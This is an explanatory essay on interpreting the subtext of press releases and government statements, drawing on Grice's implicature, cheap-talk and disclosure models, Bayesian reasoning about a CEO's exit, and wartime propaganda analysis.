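# How AI assistants should explain what official and corporate statements really mean

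## What people ask for when they ask what a statement "really means"

Companies, ministries, central banks and other public bodies announce many of their decisions in prepared texts, such as press releases and policy statements. Some readers now paste these texts into an AI assistant and ask what they "really mean". They want to know the subtext, which is what an informed reader can infer from a statement beyond its literal content. An assistant can fail them by repeating the issuer's view of events as fact, or by attributing bad motives to the issuer that the evidence does not support.

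Two invented statements illustrate the task. A company issues this one:

> Harlow Instruments today announced a strategic realignment to focus on long-term growth. A number of roles in its consumer division will be affected. Chief Executive Dana Reyes will transition to an advisory role.

A ministry issues the other:

> The government has no current plans to raise the fee.

In both cases the user adds only: "What does this really mean?"

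The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in its international survey used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Among those users, 42% asked follow-up questions, 34% asked for summaries, 33% asked whether a source was reliable and 30% asked for help making news easier to understand. These figures cover news in general rather than official statements, but they suggest that people ask the same tool for both simpler wording and judgement.

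### The requests inside the question

The user's question may contain at least five requests, and each calls for a different kind of answer.

| Request | Harlow Instruments | The ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | The company is reorganising, some consumer-division jobs will change or go, and the chief executive is leaving that post. | The government is not planning a rise at the moment. |
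| Conventions of the genre | Companies often announce job cuts by writing that "roles" will be "affected". | Governments often write "no current plans" when they do not want to rule something out. |
| What the issuer left out | The number of jobs, the dates, the reason for Reyes's move, the name of a successor. | How long "current" lasts, and whether officials are reviewing the fee. |
| The issuer's motive | Did the board push Reyes out? | Are ministers preparing the public for a rise? |
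| A prediction | Will more cuts follow? | Will the fee go up within a year? |

A competent reader of English can put a statement into plain language using the text alone. To recognize conventions and omissions, the reader also has to know other statements of the same kind. For example, they can only notice that a company hasn't named a successor if they know that companies usually do. Motive is harder to determine because a short statement seldom contains much evidence of it. Predictions also go beyond the text, though events will eventually show whether they were right.

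The wording of the question does not show which request the user is making. An employee in Harlow's consumer division probably wants the prediction, while someone learning business English may want only the plain version. An assistant that treats all five requests as the same is liable to speculate about the leadership's motives when the user only asked about vocabulary.

### Why official texts are indirect

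Several people usually work on a press release, and the person named in it may not have chosen the words. In *Constructing Press Releases*, Sleurs, Jacobs and Van Waes studied a writer at a 13-person public relations company in Antwerp in 2001, interviewing him and recording him at work. He told them that ideally he would phone the executive for a quotation. In practice he usually wrote it himself, based on what he thought the executive would say, and sent it for approval, which he mostly got without difficulty. This is a single case, but it agrees with what earlier researchers had concluded from the texts alone. These findings are a reason to be cautious about inferring an executive's state of mind from the choice of an adjective.

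Press officers also write for journalists, who may copy the text. Sleurs and colleagues describe devices that make copying easy, including a news-style opening and third-person references to the company. The Harlow statement has both. A newspaper could print its opening sentence unchanged, including the phrase "to focus on long-term growth." That phrase is an example of framing, the choice of words and emphasis that makes one view of the facts seem natural. Spin is framing that makes results look better than the reported facts support. Harlow reports no results in these three sentences, so a reader can identify the framing but cannot yet call it spin.

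Lawyers have their own reasons to keep a statement short. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a company had not discussed a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, although its subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. Its share price fell 41% when it announced that contracted storage had dropped, partly because the market for that oil had declined. An investor sued under Rule 10b-5(b), a securities anti-fraud rule. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the rule covers half-truths, meaning true statements that omit critical qualifying information, but not pure omissions. According to SCOTUSblog, a legal news site, Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who eats a whole cake. If he doesn't tell his parents, that is a pure omission, but if he tells them he had dessert, that is a half-truth.

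The ruling is narrower than it may sound, because other rules still require disclosure and the regulator can still enforce them. But it gives a company's lawyers a reason to strike out a partial explanation, since a sentence that gives only some of the reasons Reyes is leaving could mislead in a way that silence could not. A gap in a statement may therefore reflect ordinary legal caution as well as a wish to hide something.

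*Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change*, a case study of New Zealand's main science-funding agency, notes that public organisations generally have a wider range of stakeholders than private ones and work in a political setting. It argues that communication staff may use strategic ambiguity, or deliberately open wording, to manage these groups' competing demands. For the ministry, the groups might be the people who pay the fee, the finance officials who depend on the income and the opposition politicians who would quote any promise back.

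Open wording also leaves the issuer free to act later. According to *They are always ambiguous when they don't know how it will turn out* (2023), an article on organisational communication, ambiguous statements are easier to deny and make change easier. The quotation in its title suggests a less calculating explanation, that the people in charge may not know what they will do.

### Grice's account of implied meaning

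The standard account of how speakers convey more than they state comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, introduced the term implicature for a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it, and that listeners work out from context. Grice's starting point is that conversation is a purposive activity. Participants normally expect one another to contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires, an expectation that Grice calls the Cooperative Principle. More specific expectations, the maxims, fall under four headings:

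- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Implicatures arise when a remark seems to fall short of these expectations. The listener assumes that the speaker is still cooperating, works out what the speaker must think for the remark to make sense, and takes that thought as part of the message. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher knows the pupil's work and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy and is reluctant to write it down.

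The same reasoning applies to the ministry. If it had ruled out a rise, it could have written that it would not raise the fee. Instead it added "current", and a reader who assumes the word has a purpose will infer that a rise remains possible. In a similar example from Grice, a man says that a friend with a new job at a bank "hasn't been to prison yet".

Another of Grice's examples supports a milder reading. A man who is asked where a friend lives, and who knows that the questioner hopes to visit, replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The questioner needs more detail than that. The natural explanation is that the man does not know the town and will not assert what he lacks evidence for. The ministry, too, may have written "no current plans" because nobody has decided. According to Grice, when several explanations would each make sense of a remark, the speaker implicates that one or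 another of them is true, and the list may be open-ended. An assistant that presents a single hidden message as the subtext therefore often claims more than Grice's theory supports.

A speaker can cancel an implicature. If the ministry had added that the fee will stay the same until the next election, it would no longer have suggested an early rise. To recognize an implicature, the listener also needs background knowledge shared with the speaker. A first-time reader of a restructuring announcement lacks the knowledge that a journalist has gained from reading hundreds of them, which is a large part of why the first-time reader asks an assistant.

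Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, objects that Grice's approach, which still dominates research on language models, depends on assumptions about human speakers. The objection is weaker here because the assistant is interpreting an organisation run by people. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, also found that giving models a summary of Grice's theory improved their accuracy on implied meanings by up to 9.6 percentage points.

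### Issuers with interests of their own

Cooperation is a technical term in Grice's theory, and Davies (2000) argues that writers on language tend to confuse it with the everyday notion. Cooperation in Grice's sense does not require goodwill. He accepts that the participants' ultimate aims may conflict, and he counts influencing other people among the purposes of talk. The theory can therefore still apply when an issuer wants to look good.

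The difficulty comes when the issuer wants to withhold the information the reader is looking for. Suppose a journalist asks the ministry whether the fee will rise next year, and the ministry replies with the sentence about current plans. That reply is an evasion because it does not give the information asked for, even if everything in it is true. Grice's theory can account for a speaker who openly declines to answer, as a spokesperson does with "no comment", but it accounts less easily for one who only appears to answer.

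*Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) examines such a case. A prosecutor asked a witness named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself. The prosecutor had evidence of the personal account and no reason to think Bronston was being helpful. On a strictly Gricean derivation, he should not have drawn any implicature, but he did. A court convicted Bronston of perjury, and the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

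Asher and Lascarides conclude that conflicting interests do not remove an implicature but make it unsafe, meaning the listener can no longer reliably treat it as something the speaker has put on the public record. What a speaker conveys is a separate question from whether to believe it. A reader would naturally gather from Harlow's wording that Reyes's move is part of an orderly plan, but cannot tell from the wording whether it is.

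A speaker may choose wording of this kind when unsure how the listener will react. *The logic of indirect speech*, by Pinker, Nowak and Lee, treats communication as a mixture of cooperation and conflict, and models a driver who considers bribing a police officer without knowing whether the officer is honest. Let *q* be the share of honest officers, and let the bribe cost *c₀*, the ticket *c₁* and an arrest *c₂*, in rising order. Saying nothing costs *c₁*. An open offer has an expected cost of *qc₂* + (1 − *q*)*c₀*. A veiled offer that a corrupt officer will accept, but that an honest one could not prove in court, has an expected cost of *qc₁* + (1 − *q*)*c₀*. With invented figures of 50 for the bribe, 200 for the ticket, 5,000 for the arrest and half of officers honest, silence costs 200, the open offer 2,525 and the veiled one 125. The veiled offer's advantage depends on the two kinds of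 officer reacting differently. If both reacted identically, and in proportion to how direct the offer was, the driver would do best by either saying nothing or making an open offer.

The ministry's position is similar in one respect. A plain warning of a rise would anger fee-payers now, and a promise never to raise the fee would limit the government's options later. "No current plans" avoids both problems. The comparison is loose, however, because the driver speaks to one officer in private, while anyone can read a published statement and explain it to everyone else. Indirect wording may still work after its meaning has been explained. The philosopher Sam Berstler, interviewed in MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, argues that denials often work even when the meaning is obvious to everyone involved, because social norms separate official communication from unofficial communication.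 But Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, holds that speakers remain answerable for an unstated message if every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to it.

Not every phrase in an official text conceals something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the problems of theories like Grice's that speakers often have other goals and that the theories predict implicatures that are not there. An assistant that applies this reasoning to every word of a press release will find hidden meanings in most of them.

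### Faithful reading and the two errors

A faithful reading is an explanation that marks each claim as stated or inferred and presents it as confidently as the evidence warrants. For the Harlow statement, it could be: "Harlow states that it is reorganising and that Reyes will move to an advisory role. 'Roles affected' probably means job cuts, and nothing here shows whether Reyes chose to go."

Echoed framing is the error of repeating the issuer's evaluation as fact or leaving out what an informed reader would notice. An assistant does both if it writes, "Harlow is positioning itself for long-term growth, with some changes to its consumer team and a new advisory role for its chief executive." This presents the company's growth story as fact and omits the probable job cuts.

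Injected cynicism is the error of asserting hidden or discreditable motives more confidently than the evidence allows, as in "Harlow's board has fired Reyes over a failing consumer business and is using talk of growth to cover up mass layoffs." Some of this may be true, but even if a newspaper reported next month that the board had dismissed Reyes, the sentence would still have been unjustified when the assistant wrote it. An unflattering inference is not necessarily cynical. Harlow may not welcome "probably job cuts", but the wording of its statement clearly supports that inference.

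One answer can be both too trusting and too suspicious: "Harlow is entering a period of long-term growth, and the board removed Reyes for resisting the change." Here the assistant has accepted the company's forecast and invented a motive for the board, both without evidence. On a single scale from trusting to suspicious, with the faithful reading in the middle, this answer would land near the centre, and a reviewer might well mistake it for a balanced one. Telling the assistant to be more sceptical could remove the growth claim and make the story about the board worse, so a test of such answers has to count the two errors separately.

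## Reading a statement step by step

An explanation of a statement contains separate claims that need different kinds of evidence. For example, "Harlow is cutting jobs because the board has lost patience with Reyes" claims that the release's phrase "roles will be affected" usually means job cuts, that the board has lost patience with Reyes, and that this led to the cuts. The wording of the release supports only the first claim.

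A careful reader therefore splits an explanation into single claims and sorts each into one of five kinds. The table gives a possible claim of each kind for the two invented statements, and the last column lists what a reader would need to support it.

| Kind of claim | Harlow Instruments | The ministry | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the words commit the issuer to | Reyes will stop being chief executive. | On the day of the statement, the government had no plan to raise the fee. | The text, and any legal definition of its terms |
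| What such wording conventionally signals | Harlow will cut jobs. | A rise remains possible. | Earlier statements with the same wording, and what followed them |
| What is missing or changed from an earlier or standard text | Harlow names no successor and gives no reason. | The ministry has added "current" since last year. | The issuer's previous statements, comparable statements, filings and disclosure law |
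| Why the issuer chose it | The board wanted to hide a dismissal. | Ministers wanted to avoid a row. | Incentives, record of conduct, accounts from people involved |
| What will happen next | Harlow will announce more cuts. | The fee will go up within a year. | How often similar issuers acted after similar statements, budgets and timetables |

### Evidence for each kind of claim

A reader can work out what a statement commits its issuer to by asking what would make it false. In *Corporate Disclosure*, Kogan and Meursault applied a similar test to earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors. They tagged sentences by hand, then trained a model to separate falsifiable statements, such as one about opening a store, from opinions, such as "We had a great quarter." The Philadelphia Fed's summary of the work describes an opinion as something two equally informed executives could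 disagree about.

By this test, Harlow has committed to Reyes leaving the top post and to some change in some consumer-division jobs. The phrase "to focus on long-term growth" commits Harlow to almost nothing, because no later result would prove it false. The ministry has committed to a fact about a single day. Its sentence was false if officials had already scheduled a rise, but a rise that ministers decide on next spring would not make it false. Opinions still have some value as evidence. Kogan and Meursault found that opinions made up about half of earnings calls and were as informative about a company's future performance as facts were.

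A claim about what a phrase usually signals needs to rest on a series of earlier statements that used it, including those after which nothing happened. A journalist may remember three fees that went up after a statement of "no current plans" to raise them and forget thirty that did not. Counting can also show that a phrase that sounds ominous is common. Audit Analytics' *CEO and CFO Departures* found that a change of position within the company was the most common reason US companies gave for a chief executive's departure between 2016 and 2018. Such changes often involved a seat on the board or an advisory post, which a reader might otherwise take as a consolation for a dismissed executive.

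An omission is informative only if comparable issuers usually include the missing item. Everything-PR's *CEO Departures* (2026) examined 20 announcements by US-listed companies, a small and hand-picked sample. None disclosed severance pay, so readers can infer nothing from Harlow's silence about it. Eleven named a permanent successor at once and nine gave a specific reason for the departure. Because practice varies on these points, omitting them could help distinguish one kind of departure from another. The ministry's statement is most naturally compared with its own previous one. The word "current" is a change if last year's statement said "no plans", but it is not news if the ministry has issued the same sentence for ten years.

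The law also affects what an omission can mean. A company listed in the US must report a chief executive's departure within four business days, on a form called an 8-K. It must give the fact and date of the departure but need not give a reason, according to *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), a study by exechange, a firm that tracks executive departures. The same filing requirement applies whether an officer retires, resigns or is terminated, according to the regulator's guidance in PwC's *Section 117. Item 5.02*.

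Even so, the filing is worth finding before anyone interprets the press release. The filing added material context in 12 of the 20 cases that Everything-PR examined. When Starbucks replaced its chief executive, Laxman Narasimhan, its release described him as "stepping down" (Starbucks, 2024). A day later, exechange reports, the company stated in a filing that his separation was a termination "without cause" and did not result from any disagreement. Semafor's *Coffee chain Starbucks replaces CEO in executive shake-up* (2024) reported that discussions about a change had begun roughly two months earlier.

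Readers need more than an incentive to infer a motive, because an issuer may have a reason to hide something and still have nothing to hide. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) argues that when a speaker openly declines to answer, listeners can infer a motive for declining, but not the content of the missing answer. Readers often confuse these two inferences, but "the ministry did not want to commit itself" may be a sound inference even when "the ministry has decided on a rise" is not.

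The best evidence for a prediction is a record of past outcomes. A reader would want to know how often the ministry has raised fees within a year of making a similar statement, and when it next sets its budget.

### What else the issuer could have written

The same words can be revealing from one issuer and routine from another, depending on what else each could have written. Reasoning from alternatives makes this comparison explicit. The reader lists other sentences the issuer might have used, asks in what circumstances each would have been true, and estimates what each would have cost. For the ministry the list might look like this:

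| Alternative | When it would be true | Cost to the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| "We will not raise the fee before the next election." | Ministers have ruled out a rise. | They lose the option, and opponents will quote the promise if they break it. |
| "We are reviewing the fee." | A review is under way. | Fee-payers become alarmed and start lobbying. |
| "We have not decided." | Ministers are undecided. | They may look unprepared and will face the question again. |
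| "We will raise the fee next year." | Ministers have decided on a rise. | Fee-payers are angry now. |

If the ministry is truthful, "no current plans" excludes the last case. It also makes a firm decision against a rise somewhat less likely, since announcing that decision would have been popular, though ministers might have kept quiet to avoid binding themselves. The phrase does little to show whether ministers are undecided or lean towards a rise but have not yet drawn up a plan.

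If Reyes were retiring at a normal age or leaving for a larger company, Harlow could easily have said so, and that would have reassured investors. The statement gives neither reason, which is some evidence that neither is true. But if the reason were an illness in the family, Reyes might have asked the company not to publish it.

Language models appear to be better at listing alternatives than at weighing them. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, used models to propose other wordings and interpretations and then evaluate them. The proposals suited the task well. The models were better at making intuitive judgements than at judging formal or theoretical measures. The tests did not use official statements, but the result is a reason to check an assistant's weighing of alternatives more closely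 than its list of them.

### Cheap talk

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that the sender can send without expense or penalty and the receiver cannot verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. They showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

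Suppose, for example, that the ministry knows how much the fee will rise, the public considers every amount from £0 to £100 equally likely, and the ministry wants the public to expect £10 less than the true rise. If people believed exact figures, the ministry would understate the rise by £10. People would learn to add the £10 back, and the ministry would then understate by more, so exact figures cannot stay credible.

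A coarser message can. Let "small" mean a rise below some threshold *t* and "large" a rise above it. The public expects the middle of the range it hears about, which is *t*/2 for "small" and (*t* + 100)/2 for "large". At a rise of exactly *t*, the ministry must be indifferent between the two words, so the estimate it would like people to hold, *t* − 10, has to lie midway between those two figures:

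*t* − 10 = *t*/2 + 25, so *t* = 70.

The public then expects £35 after "small" and £85 after "large". If the true rise is £40, the ministry wants people to expect £30, which is closer to £35 than to £85, so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted people to underestimate the rise by £25 instead of £10, the threshold would reach £100 and the message would carry no information. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) shows that there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything when sender and receiver want the same thing, but that messages are worth no more than babbling when their interests are directly opposed.

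According to the model, vague wording may be the most precise wording that anyone would believe. An assistant explaining such wording should describe the range of possibilities rather than pick one. The theory's main weakness when applied to official texts is that it assumes lying carries no penalty. A company that lies to investors risks a lawsuit, and a false statement may end a minister's career. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure at the other.

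### When silence is bad news

When claims are fully verifiable, an issuer can withhold information but cannot misreport it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) studies a salesman in this position and finds that buyers assume the worst about anything he leaves out.

Suppose four companies are cutting 100, 200, 300 and 400 jobs, and investors know that each has a figure. If all four stay silent, investors assume the average, 250. The companies cutting 100 and 200 do better by publishing. Investors then assume 350 for each of the two that remain, so the company cutting 300 publishes as well. Only the company cutting 400 is left, and investors can infer its figure even if it stays silent. In Milgrom's equilibrium, the buyer is extremely sceptical and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant.

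This argument would make Harlow's missing job figure look very bad, but its conditions rarely hold for press releases. Disclosure itself must have no drawbacks, and the reader must be able to tell that the issuer is withholding something. Harlow may not have settled the number yet. If undecided companies also stay silent, a reader can't infer that a silent company has the worst news.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. A three-sentence announcement is closer to this case, so a reader can infer only that Harlow did not want to advertise the job figure.

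Readers often infer less from silence than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple experimental game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Someone reading their first restructuring announcement has had no such feedback, so an assistant can help by pointing out what the announcement omits.

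### When every direct answer is costly

Bavelas argues in *Equivocal Communication* that people equivocate only when every direct message would have bad consequences. In a field experiment described in *A Situational Explanation of Discourse*, Bavelas, Black and colleagues asked two groups of delegates at the Liberal Party of Canada's 1984 leadership convention whether the party could win the next election under John Turner, the leading candidate. Turner's supporters could easily say yes, but delegates backing a rival would help Turner by saying yes and disparage the party by saying no. Bavelas and colleagues call this an avoidance-avoidance conflict and attribute vague speech to it.

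The ministry is in such a conflict, since either a warning or a promise would harm it in some way. Audiences seem to accept vagueness in these cases. Improbable Research's *Nonstraightforwardness* (2012) describes experiments led by Susan Kline in which people judged equivocal corporate messages appropriate in avoidance-avoidance situations but preferred direct ones elsewhere. So a reader should ask whether the issuer could have answered directly with little harm to itself, because vagueness is harder to excuse if it could.

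Buslig and Roiger, in *Interpersonal Deception VIII*, reanalysed five of the Bavelas studies and treated equivocation as a common type of deception. Equivocal statements scored lower than truthful ones on clarity and completeness. This finding is compatible with Bavelas's account, because a speaker can leave a question unanswered without trying to create a false belief. The more serious limit is that a reader who knows about the conflict can explain why a statement is vague but still can't tell what is true. A ministry that has secretly settled on a rise and one that has settled nothing would both have reason to avoid a direct answer.

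### Ordinary causes of vagueness

A statement can be vague without anyone planning to mislead. The policy may be undecided, or lawyers may be cautious about half-truths. Disclosure rules may also require only a few facts, and a company may stop once it has supplied them.

Litigation particularly affects announcements about executives. According to exechange, employment agreements usually define the grounds for dismissing a chief executive "for cause", the standards are strict, and the attempt can end in court. Boards therefore seldom try. Audit Analytics found that fewer than 1% of the filings it analysed from 2016 to 2018 gave dismissal for cause as the reason. exechange adds that boards also have to protect the departing executive's personal rights.

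When the same pressures lead issuers to use the same neutral phrase for both friendly and hostile departures, the phrase is not evidence of either. None of this shows that a particular issuer is innocent.

### A worked example: did the board push Reyes out?

Bayes' rule puts a number on how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It needs a base rate, which is how often the hypothesis is true in similar cases before anyone looks at the particular statement. It also needs the frequency of the evidence when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. For a forced exit *F*, a voluntary exit *V* and evidence *E*:

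P(*F* | *E*) = P(*E* | *F*) P(*F*) / [P(*E* | *F*) P(*F*) + P(*E* | *V*) P(*V*)]

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that boards force 40 percent of departing chief executives out. The word "transition" appears in 90 percent of announcements of forced exits and 80 percent of announcements of voluntary ones. The company names no successor and states no reason in 60 percent of forced exits and 20 percent of voluntary ones. In 100 departures, this gives:

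| Departures | Forced | Voluntary | Share forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Announcement uses "transition" | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| No successor and no stated reason | 24 | 12 | 67% |

The euphemism "transition" changes the estimate by only three points, because companies use it for nearly everyone who leaves, while the omissions change it by 27 points. An assistant that treats "transition" as code for a firing is relying on the weaker evidence, even though the word is the most suspicious-sounding part of the sentence.

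A likelihood ratio expresses the same thing in one number, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, for "transition" and 60/20, or 3, for the omissions. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the new odds. The starting odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The omissions raise them to 2, a probability of 67 percent, and "transition" then raises them to 2.25, a probability of 69 percent.

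That last multiplication is valid only if the two cues are independent within each group. Among forced exits, companies that omit the successor and the reason must be as likely as others to write "transition", and the same must hold among voluntary exits. The cues may not be independent, since a law firm's template might supply the word and leave out the reason in every case. If every announcement with the omissions also used "transition", the word would add no information and the estimate would stay at 67 percent.

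The error is small here but can become large. Suppose companies never omit the successor without also omitting the reason, or the reverse, but a reader treats the two omissions as separate cues, each with a ratio of 3. The reader then multiplies by 9 instead of 3 and arrives at 86 percent, having counted the same evidence twice. The example therefore combines the two omissions into one cue.

The estimate must also account for evidence that the exit was voluntary, such as Reyes staying on as an adviser. If companies offered such roles half as often after forced exits as after voluntary ones (another invented figure), regardless of what their statements omitted, the estimated chance that Reyes was forced out would fall from 67 to 50 percent.

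### What data on real departures show

Tayan (2017) notes in *Retired or Fired* that published rates of forced departure run from 3 to 40 percent, so the base rate of 40 percent used here is at the top of the range. With the invented ratio of 3 for the omissions, a base rate of 3 percent would give an 8 percent probability that the departure was forced, and a base rate of 40 percent would give 67 percent.

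The most transparent source is the open database described in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021). Coders read news coverage and filings for 4,141 CEO departures and assigned each to one of eight categories. They classed 1,023, about 25%, as dismissals for performance or personal conduct. The share rises to about 30% after removing cases with missing information and an "other" category that includes interim CEOs and mergers. An independent coder rechecked 200 cases and agreed on 87%. The coders assumed a departure was voluntary unless they found enough evidence against it, so the database probably misses some quiet dismissals.

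Gentry and colleagues compared their data with three earlier datasets and found disagreement in 10 to 25% of cases about whether an executive had been dismissed. Some of these cases involved executives who stayed on in another role, as Reyes will. For example, Ray Irani left the top job at Occidental Petroleum at 75 and remained on the board. One dataset recorded his exit as voluntary, but Gentry and colleagues point to pressure from large investors and conclude that it was negotiated but forced. An advisory role may therefore be weaker evidence of a friendly exit than it appears.

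exechange takes a different approach with its Push-out Score, which runs from 0 to 10. Its analysts award a point for each of nine warning signs, including short notice, a weak share price, odd language in the announcement, an unclear reason and problems with the succession. An openly forced exit scores 10. exechange counts scores of 8 or more as forced, which gives 33% of 2,705 departures from large US companies between 2017 and 2025. The share was 18.7% in 2017 and 39.8% in 2025, so the choice of year alone can double the base rate.

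The share of chief executive departures counted as forced depends on the definition as much as on the year. *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) estimates how often chief executives leave when performance is good and attributes departures above that rate to worse performance, without labelling individual exits. By this measure, close to half of departures are performance-induced, compared with the 20% that earlier studies classed as forced. But that half includes executives who resign after a bad year without being asked to.

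The next table applies the invented ratio of 3 to each of these base rates.

| Base rate | Share of departures | Estimate after the omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Gentry and colleagues, all departures | 25% | 50% |
| Gentry and colleagues, without "other" and missing | 30% | 56% |
| exechange, 2017–2025 | 33% | 60% |
| exechange, 2025 | 39.8% | 66% |
| Jenter and Lewellen, performance-induced | about 50% | 75% |

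A real case gives some reason for caution about the higher figures. When the chief executive of the restaurant chain El Pollo Loco resigned in 2017, the company's five-sentence announcement cited "personal reasons" and offered no praise or thanks. The company had no successor ready, and its share price had fallen sharply. This is more evidence than Harlow's three sentences contain, yet Tayan reports a Push-out Score of 5, meaning that a forced and a voluntary exit were about equally plausible.

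Real data on wording broadly support the example. *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (Larcker, Tayan and Watts, 2022) examined 1,399 departures and found that "retired", "resigned" and "stepped down" each occurred across a range of Push-out Scores. Only openly worded terminations clearly indicated a forced exit. In exechange's data, departures explained by the notorious excuse of spending time with family had an average score of 5.7, the same as departures overall. Those explained by "to pursue other opportunities" averaged higher, at 7.6.

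Succession varied more with the score. Larcker and colleagues found that companies almost always named a permanent successor when the score was low, while high-scoring departures were split fairly evenly between permanent and interim successors. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring itself, because exechange's analysts count succession problems and unclear reasons when they set the score. Using the scores to calculate a likelihood ratio for Harlow's omissions would therefore count the omissions twice. A sound ratio would have to come from departures whose cause became known in some other way, as it did when Starbucks filed its 8-K.

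## How specialists read official language and how often they are right

An estimate of whether a board pushed out its chief executive is hard to check, because the truth often never comes out. The truth does come out for a few other kinds of official language. Documents captured at the end of the Second World War showed which inferences American analysts had correctly drawn from German broadcasts. People who read central bank statements find out within months whether the bank raised its rate. These records give some idea of how reliably people can read subtext and why they make mistakes.

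### German wartime broadcasts

The US government began analysing foreign broadcasts in 1941. Harold Graves, who came to Washington to organise the service, later recalled that he had no idea how to begin until someone suggested that scientific analysts should classify and count. According to the CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memo on the history of this work, the analysts soon found they could see patterns without counting. They did not adopt Harold Lasswell's quantitative methods, used in a parallel project he led at the Library of Congress, because those methods simplified too much and took too long. They also abandoned a coding system that the psychologist Jerome Bruner and others had built for them. Instead they relied on detailed knowledge of how German media had behaved. Hans Speier, who headed the German section, required them to note how much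 authority stood behind each commentary.

Graves explained the reasoning to Congress in 1944 using the example of a boy who has been in a fight. When asked who won, the boy replies that his opponent didn't fight fair, and his parents know at once that he lost. Similarly, Graves argued, German atrocity stories could be a sign that the war was going badly for Germany. The CIA memo points out a weakness in the comparison. Everyone knows how boys talk about fights, but a congressman could accept the inference about Germany only after seeing earlier cases in which German radio had used such stories to distract from defeats.

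Alexander George, one of the wartime analysts, examined how analysts tried to predict an opponent's next initiative from his propaganda in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1955). His book *Propaganda Analysis* (1959) tested the German section's work as a whole. George described the section's analysts as reasoning backwards. They started with the content of a broadcast, inferred what the propagandists wanted it to achieve, and then looked for something that would explain that goal, such as the leaders' expectations, their plans or a change in the situation.

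In an invented example, German radio stops predicting victory by summer and starts praising endurance. The leadership might want to prepare listeners for a longer war, perhaps because it has lost faith in its summer plans or because it has suffered a defeat that the public has not heard about. The analyst cannot tell which from the broadcast alone, and so has to know how the same stations handled earlier setbacks.

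George tested such inferences against captured German documents, particularly the diaries of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and concluded that 81 percent were accurate. *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a CIA review of his book, describes 20 case studies in which he reconstructed the analysts' reasoning and checked their conclusions against the historical record.

This is a good result, but the percentage covers only the inferences that George could score, which excludes those that left no trace in the records. The more of these there were, the less certain the analysts' overall accuracy is. If they had made 100 inferences and the records settled 70 of them (invented figures), 81 percent would mean about 57 correct, and the share for all 100 could be anywhere from 57 to 87 percent. George was also assessing his own former office. Some of the inferences may have been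 easy, so the figure would be more informative next to the score of a well-informed person who had not heard the broadcasts. As of 1988, according to the CIA memo, nobody had published a comparable study of the analysts who covered other countries during the war.

When German propaganda promised retaliation against Britain, British analysts inferred that Germany really had some kind of new weapon. They assumed that German propaganda would not deliberately mislead the German public on this point. They also assumed that Goebbels would avoid making the promise too long before Germany could keep it, which helped them estimate when the weapon would be ready. The American analysts, working from the same kind of material, did less well.

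They also did poorly before the Allied landings in North Africa. According to the CIA review, nobody had told them to look for signs of German concern about that region, so they kept searching for German views on a second front across the English Channel or in northern Europe. An assistant can make the same mistake when a user asks only whether the ministry will raise the fee. It may search the statement for hints of an increase and miss a sentence that narrows who is exempt from paying.

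George also recognised that a government may decide not to prepare its public for a major action because doing so would give the action away. A lack of hints therefore means little when the issuer depends on surprise.

### Chinese warning phrases

Diplomatic warnings are more like a fixed code than radio propaganda is. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, studied how the Chinese government has signalled that it may use force. In many cases, before using force, it issued a series of threats meant mainly to deter the other side. Their case studies run from 1961 to 2004, and they conclude that such signals remain a central tool of Chinese policy.

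The warnings escalate in steps, starting with routine protests. At higher levels, more senior sources speak, and the wording first hints at force and then mentions it openly. To judge how serious a warning is, a reader has to know who normally uses a phrase and what happened after its earlier uses, because how angry the warning sounds is a poor guide.

In one case from the CIA memo, the Chinese foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" in 1971 about an alleged intrusion by an American plane. China had not retaliated after any of the previous 495 warnings, which went back to 1958, even though the phrase sounds like the prelude to an attack. If each warning had carried a 0.6 percent chance of retaliation, there would have been only about a 5 percent chance of seeing none after 495 warnings. An analyst could therefore put the risk below 0.6 percent, provided that nothing else had changed.

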